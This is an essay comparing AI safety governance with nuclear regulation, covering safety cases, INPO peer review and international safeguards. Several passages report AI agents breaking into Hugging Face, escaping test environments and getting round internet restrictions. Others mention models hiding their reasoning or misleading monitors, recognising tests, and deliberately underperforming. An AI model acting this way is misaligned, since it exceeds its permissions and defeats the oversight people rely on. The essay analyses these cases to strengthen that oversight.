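The operator of a British nuclear site must write a safety case, keep it up to date, and review it thoroughly about every ten years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes the principles by which it judges these cases, but leaves the operator to decide how to show that the plant is safe. A case might claim that cooling will continue after the site loses outside power. The operator would support this claim with an argument about its backup generators, based on test results and maintenance records. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context", so a case for one use does not cover another.

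British law requires an operator to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even after it has met a numerical target. It must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add. The regulator publishes targets to guide its judgement. For a new facility, it expects the annual risk of an accident at the site killing 100 or more people to be below 1 in 100,000, and ideally below 1 in 10 million.

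The safety-case approach suits unusual designs because nobody has to write a rule for each one in advance, and it gives the work to the people who know the plant best. But those people also want approval. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is dangerous instead.

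The best-known example of the problem she worried about comes from military aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had recently accepted a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. Its writers had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because the type had been flying for more than 30 years. He also complained that safety cases in general had become long, expensive documents that contractors produced to satisfy a requirement, and he suggested renaming them "risk cases".

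### Safety cases for AI

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes the closest AI counterpart to the NRC's goals. A regulator would set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of catastrophe, and a developer would have to show that the risk from its work stayed below every limit. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a global security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for AI escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. The paper presents the NRC's goals as requirements, which makes the nuclear precedent look stricter than it is.

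Their limits also don't specify a time period. A reactor goal applies to one reactor for one year. If the 1 in 100,000 limit applied to each new model, and ten developers each released five models a year, the total risk could reach about 1 in 2,000 a year. A regulator would have to decide whether to limit the risk from each model, each company or the whole industry.

Wasil and his colleagues would accept evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, culture and emergency planning. In one behavioural experiment, a novice helps train a model on a task they cannot judge well. An expert then checks whether the model learned the task or only learned to give answers the novice would like. To test tools for reading a model's internals, researchers would mix deliberately deceptive models with honest ones that behave identically on the test questions,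 and see whether the tools could distinguish them. Wasil and his colleagues concede that such tools had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make that a model is safe. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. Once that is no longer true, the developer can argue that its controls would prevent one, or that the model would not cause one even if it could. For systems much more capable than people, the developer would, as a last resort, rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust. Each argument is harder to prove than the one before, so the case for safety gets weaker as the possible harm grows.

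Heidy Khlaaf, who used to assess the safety of nuclear plants, according to DailyAI, supports nuclear-style regulation of AI but doubts the predictions of extinction that made the comparison popular. In the TIME article *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) objected that these predictions rested on a "hypothetical and unproven risk" from artificial general intelligence. Her case for regulation concerns the systems that companies already sell. A nuclear operator has to demonstrate the safety of each plant it wants to run, and she argues that companies that compare their products to reactors should accept a similar burden. In a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits the same year, she proposed that assessors first define the conditions in which an AI system will operate. A model sold for every purpose has no single set of conditions, so its developer could make a safety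 case for only one use at a time.

Khlaaf later opposed loosening nuclear regulation to power AI data centres, in a November 2025 report written with Sofia Guerra for the AI Now Institute and summarised in *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*. Both support nuclear energy. In remarks published by the institute, Guerra said that "it's safe because we make it safe", through long licensing work and study of past failures. If she is right, AI companies should do similar work, since copying only the paperwork would achieve little.

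OpenAI adopted some of this approach after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

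The guidelines include a good answer to Leveson's objection. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and separately estimates the risk, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument, and a newly discovered flaw that could invalidate it triggers a plan to pause every affected run. After investigating a serious incident, the company would publish its findings.

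But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the company's leaders decide whether its own case is good enough, whereas a British operator must convince a regulator that can refuse permission. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He thought the guidelines were a good list to aim for but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, in part because a list of known dangers leaves out unknown ones. OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but that post describes its safeguards without setting out a complete case for a particular model.

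In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to hide that ability by deliberately doing badly on tests. In October 2025, it published a report on the risk that a real model, Claude Opus 4, would sabotage the work of the people using it. Anthropic argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and probably could not carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed, and it judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning and evidence.

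That review is encouraging because an outside group read the argument closely and published its objections. But the report came out about five months after the model, and "very low" is hard to compare with any limit. Specialists in other industries are less impressed with the field as a whole. Feakins and her colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, found significant limitations in how AI researchers had adapted safety cases, and used their own worked example to show how established methods could improve such cases.

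### Missing data, shared weaknesses and attackers

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged methods for assessing general-purpose AI "too nascent" for good quantitative analysis of risk. Companies had set numerical thresholds anyway. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) found that they had not rigorously justified these numbers, and that their frameworks neglected catastrophes in which a model is only one contributing cause. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argued that private companies should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. The NRC's goals were chosen by a public body, though they had similar measurement problems.

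Testing can fill only part of the gap. To be 95 percent confident that something fails less than once in 100,000 times, a tester needs about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. Nobody can test a reactor that many times, so nuclear engineers have to calculate its risk of failure from its parts. An AI developer can easily give a model 300,000 tasks, but the result applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model built for long-running work that failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests, which will help with those failures but may miss other kinds.

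More trials don't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, has warned about this. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise tests. The experiment with planted deceptive models would show whether researchers can catch a model that hides its intentions. But researchers built those models to be deceptive, and a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might hide it differently.

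Robinson also wants AI companies to have layers of redundancy like those of a nuclear plant. OpenAI now describes several, including restricted computing environments, monitoring, and training that makes models less inclined to misbehave. As the event tree shows, the number of layers matters less than whether they fail for different reasons. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that employees at leading companies told Axios that some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or misleading the people who monitor them. A model that did this well could get past both the tests and the monitors, just as the fire at Browns Ferry disabled several cooling systems. InfoCom notes that OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so this layer weakens as the potential harm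 grows.

A barrier that works without anyone knowing what the model intends is therefore especially valuable. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is sensible, but such barriers also fail. In September an agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot.

Human attackers cause a different problem because they choose the conditions in which a safeguard has to work. Suppose each attempt to get dangerous help from a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. They can then share the method with others, which makes the original failure rate a poor guide to how often the safeguard will fail.

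Nuclear engineers also lack a reliable way to estimate the probability of sabotage. Rasmussen's team left it out of its calculations, and the NRC still handles it mostly without probabilities. The agency specifies the kind of attacking force that a plant must be able to defeat, then sends a trained team to stage mock attacks. An AI regulator could do the same for misuse. It would specify an attacker's skill, time and budget, hire people who match the description, and require the developer to withstand their attacks. A pass or fail against that attacker would be easier to defend than an invented probability.

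### Normal accidents and the value of rough estimates

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that all such precautions would eventually fail for some technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he argued that a system with two properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, whatever its managers do. Its parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and it is tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add parts that can interact. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

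Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong. Aircraft carrier crews land jets on a moving deck at short intervals, and air traffic controllers handle thousands of flights a day, both with few serious accidents. The researchers found that these organisations train constantly, encourage people to report mistakes, keep people and equipment in reserve, and let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared how well their theory and Perrow's fit the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many more close calls than the good safety record suggested, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

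Perrow's description fits a large group of AI agents fairly well, because they interact in unplanned ways and act faster than people can follow. The Berkeley researchers' reply is harder to apply to AI companies, because the organisations they studied had done similar work for years, put safety above output, and knew their equipment well. Robinson says that OpenAI goes from launch to launch without enough care. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that rules and new laws are not enough and that the culture has to change. A regulator cannot order a company to have a good culture, but it can slow launches and require looser coupling, for example by limiting how many agents may work together or making them wait for a person's approval before certain actions.

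Defenders of risk assessment can argue that its estimates are useful even when they are inaccurate. Their best evidence is a review that the NRC requested in 1988, when it asked American utilities to examine every plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. Most utilities used probabilistic risk assessment, and nearly all found improvements worth making without needing an accurate figure for total risk. If one sequence of failures appears ten times as likely as the rest, engineers should probably deal with it first, even if every figure is too low. Writing down an estimate also exposes the assumptions behind it. A developer who claims that two safeguards make an accident 1,000 times less likely has to explain why the safeguards would not fail together.

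Officials may start treating a rough estimate as proof, as the public summary of Rasmussen's study encouraged them to do. For now, AI developers and regulators should use estimates to compare safeguards and find the weakest, not to approve a model on the basis of a calculated risk such as 1 in 100,000.

Better estimates will require records of near misses. Since 1979 the NRC has run a programme that examines incidents at American plants and calculates how close each came to damaging the core. AI companies could supply similar data if they had to report every attempt by a model to escape its restrictions, including attempts that a safeguard stopped. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI's guidelines to count these as incidents. Regulators could then estimate how often models make such attempts and how often each barrier holds, though they would still miss any attempt that a model hid.

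## Inspection by competitors after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, so the fuel survived. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers. The company had not done so eighteen months later, when the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in a reactor at nearly full power.

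### The accident and the Kemeny Commission

The accident started at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, as designed, but the fuel kept giving off heat. A relief valve then stuck open. Its light on the control panel went out because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve had shut. They cut back the emergency pumps because a reading on another instrument led them to think the system was too full of water. Nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and people nearby received very small doses.

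President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported in October that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have stayed minor if people had not made it worse. But it did not put most of the blame on the operators. Their training had not prepared them for this kind of failure, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had passed on the lesson of Davis-Besse. The commission also warned that when rules become numerous and complicated, people start to mistake compliance for safety. It told the industry to set and police higher standards of its own, and to study operating experience systematically.

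The accident also hurt utilities that had done nothing wrong. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for months and had other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut down for changes. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. In December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In an account held by the NRC, INPO says its members are committed because they recognise that any one utility's actions affect all the others.

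### How INPO works

INPO describes its methods in a chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). It has a staff of about 375 and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. Around a third of its technical staff are utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months. Utilities also lend about 650 people a year for short assignments, so a maintenance specialist from one company may help judge the maintenance at another and bring back ideas.

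A team visits each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review by 18 to 25 people and a smaller visit. Its members study the plant's data beforehand and watch the staff during busy periods, such as refuelling shutdowns. They put operating crews through simulated emergencies. They compare what they see with INPO's standards, which are often stricter than the NRC's rules. At the end, the team gives the plant an overall mark from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. It may also report impressions that it cannot fully document, in the hope that the company will act before measurable problems develop.

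INPO cannot fine a utility or close a reactor. If a utility's chief executive does not respond, INPO can go to the board of directors, and it can eventually suspend the company's membership. It also gives its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own, and a bad mark can raise a plant's premiums.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees thought that embarrassment mattered more than money. In the years he studied, INPO's president showed chief executives at a private meeting how every company's plants had scored. The executive with the worst plant in the country had to sit among the people whose opinion he valued most, and they all knew that his plant could ruin theirs. Rees called this communitarian regulation. He also thought that it depended on the NRC, which could order a plant to shut down if its executive was willing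 to live with a bad score. INPO's procedures draw on the NRC's authority by having inspection teams tell utilities to report any violations of federal rules the teams find. If a utility doesn't report a violation, INPO makes sure that the NRC learns of it.

INPO's other main job is to run the information exchange that was missing in 1978. Plants report equipment failures and mistakes, the most urgent within six working days, and INPO's analysts look for patterns. In 2024, for example, INPO noticed that sudden reactor shutdowns were becoming more common and traced much of the increase to four systems, including the main transformers and the pumps that return water to the steam generators. The analysts also issue recommendations, and members must act on those in the two most serious categories. INPO checks on later visits whether they did.

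### Whether INPO made reactors safer

American plants improved a great deal between 1980 and 2000. Their average capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that a plant produces, rose from 56 percent to 88 percent. Automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year to less than one. The combined radiation dose of workers at an average reactor fell by about 85 percent, from roughly 790 person-rem to 120.

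Of these, the fall in automatic shutdowns is the best evidence about accident risk. Each unplanned shutdown is an initiating event like those in the event tree above, so fewer shutdowns mean fewer chances for safety systems to fail. Capacity factor is weaker evidence because it measures reliability, and a company could raise it by putting off repairs.

It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because every American utility joined, leaving researchers no similar plants outside the scheme to compare with its members. Starting the comparison in 1980 also makes the later improvement look larger, since plants stood idle for modifications after Three Mile Island and workers received radiation doses while making them. The NRC tightened its own rules on training, control rooms and maintenance. Several poor performers closed in the 1990s, which raised the average of the rest, and companies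 learned to run reactors for longer between refuellings. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's own trade association, NEI, credits the utilities' culture, the NRC and its use of risk assessment alongside INPO.

Competition explains some of the later gains. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that these changes and the consolidation of ownership raised operating performance by about 10 percent, mainly through fewer and shorter outages. But workers' radiation doses and automatic shutdowns had already fallen by more than half before 1990. INPO and the NRC are the most likely causes of that earlier improvement. Because they worked on the same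 plants at the same time, nobody can really separate their effects.

### Peach Bottom, Davis-Besse and secrecy

INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years before the NRC closed it in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done little in response to the criticism. After the shutdown, INPO's president wrote to the company's directors, harshly blaming its management, and its two top executives soon left. Rees's book describes the case as a turning point for INPO. The case also suggests that peer review needs a regulator behind it, because the directors acted only after the NRC's shutdown had stopped the plant from earning money.

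Neither peers nor officials acted in time to prevent the 2002 incident at Davis-Besse, where a leak had eaten into the reactor's lid. The leak had gone on for years, during which INPO would have evaluated the plant more than once. There were visible signs, including rust that clogged air filters inside the building so quickly that workers at times changed them every other day. The owner later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about the condition of the lid. In the NRC's *External Stakeholder Survey Results*, the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the agency's performance indicators had also missed long-standing failures at the plant. In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for this type of leak and corrosion.

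The public cannot check what INPO told the owner of Davis-Besse, because INPO's evaluations are confidential. INPO says that plant workers would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could use what they said, and it expects members to keep its documents out of lawsuits. In 1984 an antinuclear group asked the NRC for INPO reports. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them, since INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them.

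This secrecy is easier to accept because the NRC publishes its own ratings, so people who live near a reactor can look up the government's rating without seeing INPO's. In its latest annual assessment, the NRC put no reactor in the bottom three of its five categories, the lowest of which requires a plant to shut down. There is no public rating of AI developers, so a confidential one would be harder to defend.

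### Victor's proposal and its rivals

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, proposed an INPO for AI in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He disclosed that he sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he knows the organisation well but is hardly neutral about it. Victor says regulation has two jobs. The first is to learn about new risks and spread that knowledge, and the second is to impose rules and punish firms that break them. He thinks an industry can do the first job better than a government because it employs the people who know what to look for. Under his proposal, a few large companies working in the US would start the scheme and others would join later.

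He admits that AI companies will not want to lend out their best engineers or share their secrets. He proposes hiring engineers who worry about AI safety and paying them enough to stay. This is sensible, but it changes the model. INPO's visitors spread good practice by returning to their own plants. Permanent inspectors can report faults, but they would not bring better methods back to a developer.

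Victor described another limit in an interview for KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* Some risks come from operating a technology and others from inventing it, and INPO's experience is mostly with operation. Its inspectors compare one reactor with dozens of similar ones. A laboratory training the world's most capable model has no such peers, and even the best visiting expert may never have seen the behaviour that matters.

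The AI industry already has a safety group, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members exchange research and, under an agreement announced in 2025, information about threats and dangerous capabilities. According to TechCentral, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum in July 2026. Like INPO, the Forum helps its members share information, but it does not send teams to inspect them or grade them.

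In September Amodei called for third-party evaluators with permanent access to check each developer's safety measures (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). They would see far more than a team that tests a finished model for a few weeks. Victor objects that such evaluators lack INPO's independence. The strength of his objection depends on who chooses and pays them. A nuclear plant must admit the NRC's resident inspectors and cannot have them replaced for being difficult. Musk suggested that laboratories test one another's models before release. His proposal is closer to INPO, but it would cover only the model, whereas INPO also examines how managers run the plant.

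The White House accord of 29 September uses auditors instead of competitors as inspectors. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to the controls described earlier, and Trump called the agreement morally binding. On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then.

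These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. But a company that hires its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and under the accord as the White House has described it, rivals do not see the result. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reasonably asks who will audit the auditors, though her firm sells AI audits and would gain from accreditation. INPO partly avoids this problem because its evaluators come from companies that would suffer if they overlooked a serious danger. A paid auditor has an incentive to be lenient, because being too strict loses it a client and being too lenient might only hurt its reputation somewhat.

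### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, chose a different model in July 2026: the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, often under a public regulator. It examines American brokers and can fine or expel them. Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public must join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

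Hassabis's body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for deceptive behaviour. Industry would pay most of the cost, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board. TechCentral explains that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models sold in the US would have to pass them, including foreign and open-weight models. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Constantin (2026) adds in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could slow the whole industry if necessary.

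A legal duty to pass would give the plan more power than INPO has ever had, but the plan is weaker in another respect because it concentrates on the model just before release. Fladgate's September review lists escapes from test environments at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. A test in the last month before launch would come too late to prevent accidents like these. An INPO team would ask how the company runs its test environments.

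The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* supports the general idea but raises a concern about who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings were far too generous. The article, by three specialists in AI policy, recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but that the people who decide what counts as safe be funded from other sources. It also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be a very attractive target for spies. INPO faces less of this risk because, although it holds sensitive information, hackers can't steal a reactor through its computers.

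Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of 2026. The Trump administration was considering a similar watchdog in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Three of the largest developers were working on the idea in September, but there was still no consensus on how to proceed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). No company or agency appears to have announced a launch by early December, and by then the administration had turned its attention to the accord.

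### Why utilities cooperated

The owners of nuclear plants had more to lose from one another's accidents than AI companies do. Each had billions of dollars in machines that it could not move or use for anything else, and a frightened public could close them all. AI companies share some of this risk. In September, four of their leaders endorsed a slower pace of development after a run of incidents at several laboratories. But an AI company can also profit from a rival's accident by advertising itself as the safer choice, and customers can switch to it within days, whereas nobody in 1979 could switch to a different utility. Victor doubts that any AI incident so far has been bad enough to produce a serious system of self-regulation.

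The biggest difference between nuclear utilities and AI developers is competition. Most American utilities were regional monopolies when they founded INPO, and state regulators generally let them recover their costs from customers. An engineer who helped another utility's plant took no business away from his employer. INPO survived the later opening of electricity markets to competition. Catherine Hausman (2014) compared reactors that utilities sold to competitive companies with those they kept, and found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. Competition therefore does not necessarily end cooperation on safety. But every reactor produces the same electricity, so a better way to inspect a pipe gives a reactor's owner only a modest advantage. AI developers compete on how capable their models are, and an inspector checking whether training was safe would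 have to examine the methods that make those models capable.

In a small trial in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, including faults. They tested models that were already on sale and did not give each other access to their training runs or internal systems. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its Claude models, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of use. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. The companies could cooperate on safety during a commercial dispute, at least on finished products.

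AI companies would probably find it easiest to share reports of incidents and near misses. Describing how an agent got past a network restriction can help another company close the same gap without revealing how the agent was trained. INPO likewise leaves power-market data and the details of individual evaluations out of the material it circulates. In November several governments signed a voluntary French-led declaration that includes early warnings of serious "cyber and AI control incidents", and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft joined them, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* Florian Martin-Bariteau, a legal expert quoted in the article, expects little from the declaration without regulators to follow up. Inspecting one another's training is legally riskier than sharing incident reports, since rivals that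 agreed on how fast to proceed could break competition law. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests.

The American government currently provides very little of the pressure that the NRC used to support INPO. Its centre for testing AI models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about a tenth of INPO's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Victor told KPBS that nearly every successful case of self-regulation had a government ready to impose something worse, and he considers the weakness of that threat a "huge risk".

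The federal government can already act against an AI company. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which stayed offline for two weeks. Anthropic said the negotiations followed no rules or protocol. Such a threat does little to strengthen peer review, because a company cannot avoid it by doing well in a review. By contrast, the owner of Peach Bottom knew which rules its operators had broken and what it had to fix before the NRC would let the plant restart. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to suspend models, a developer would find a peer-review team's warning much harder to ignore.

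## International control of nuclear material

INPO is backed by the NRC, which can close a plant whose owner ignores its peers. Governments have no authority above them with similar power. Their first plan for controlling atomic weapons would have created such an authority and given it all the material that could be used to make a bomb. When that plan failed, they settled for a weaker system in which countries keep their own nuclear material and international inspectors check how they use it.

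### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the US State Department asked a committee led by Dean Acheson, the department's second most senior official, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company, chaired the committee's panel of advisers, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March, rejected any system that relied on inspection alone. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owner intended. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the report, inspectors might also know too little to recognise new threats.

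The advisers instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do work that the advisers considered safe, such as medical research with radioactive isotopes. Reserving the dangerous work for the Authority would make cheating much easier to recognise, because a country running its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be alerted but not left defenceless.

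President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He kept the plan's international authority but added swift punishment for violators. He also wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in these cases, since it would otherwise let them block action against themselves or their allies.

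He also said the US would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. In the meantime, the Authority's surveyors would look for uranium across the Soviet Union while the US kept the only bombs in the world. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, so each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Under his proposal, countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and would discuss controls afterwards.

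Changing the order would probably not have won Soviet agreement. The US and its allies had a majority in the UN, so without a veto, the Soviet Union's rivals would have decided whether it had cheated. The Authority would have run part of the Soviet economy, and its inspectors would have seen much of the rest. Stalin was also building a bomb and may never have intended to stop. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission approved the American plan in December 1946, and vetoed it in the Security Council in 1948. It tested its first bomb in August 1949.

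Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied these years for lessons about other technologies. They found that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". For example, an American official who expected Moscow to refuse could support international control without giving anything up. In an extract reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, they name two conditions that make governments take such schemes seriously: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. The plan failed in 1946 even though both conditions existed and people had seen what the bomb did to two cities. Secrecy made agreement harder. In Hatz's summary of their argument, secrecy can harm both a government's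 own deliberations and the trust needed for cooperation.

Lilienthal later concluded that his approach had been misguided. According to Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, he realised that atomic energy had not turned out as he and other experts expected in the late 1940s. Anyone drafting an AI treaty today could misjudge AI in the same way, because they have to guess which uses and inputs will matter in ten years.

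The closest AI counterpart to the Atomic Development Authority is a single international laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced models. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one in 2023, called the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would stop rival laboratories from racing each other, but the US and China would both have to hand over their best technology to an institution that neither controlled. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that such a monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, which is roughly what governments chose for nuclear material.

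### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The IAEA began work in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. It helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and it runs safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections. It therefore both promotes and oversees nuclear technology, two roles that Congress separated in the US in 1974. Many countries would have had little reason to join an agency that only inspected them.

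Most countries accept these checks because they belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the US, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and place all their nuclear material under safeguards. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

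Safeguards begin with bookkeeping. A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104 kg, they have to decide whether someone took the missing kilogram or the measurements were slightly off.

The IAEA judges how much unaccounted-for material matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for some waste. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics say a skilled designer would need less, so the agency's figure may be too high.

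Bookkeeping works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, and less well for liquids and powders. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel may produce 8,000 kg a year. If its measurements are uncertain by 1 percent, its annual accounts are uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan disclosed that the accounts of its Tokai plant were short by 206 kg over 25 years. Officials later attributed most of this to measurement errors and plutonium that had gone into the waste. Because accounts can be this uncertain, inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for traces of material that a country has not declared.

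### What inspectors missed in Iraq and found in North Korea

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1980s, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha. They checked only the material that Iraq had declared and found it all there. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a secret bomb programme with thousands of employees. Iraq had been enriching uranium with giant electromagnets at sites it had never declared, and had done some of the secret work in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

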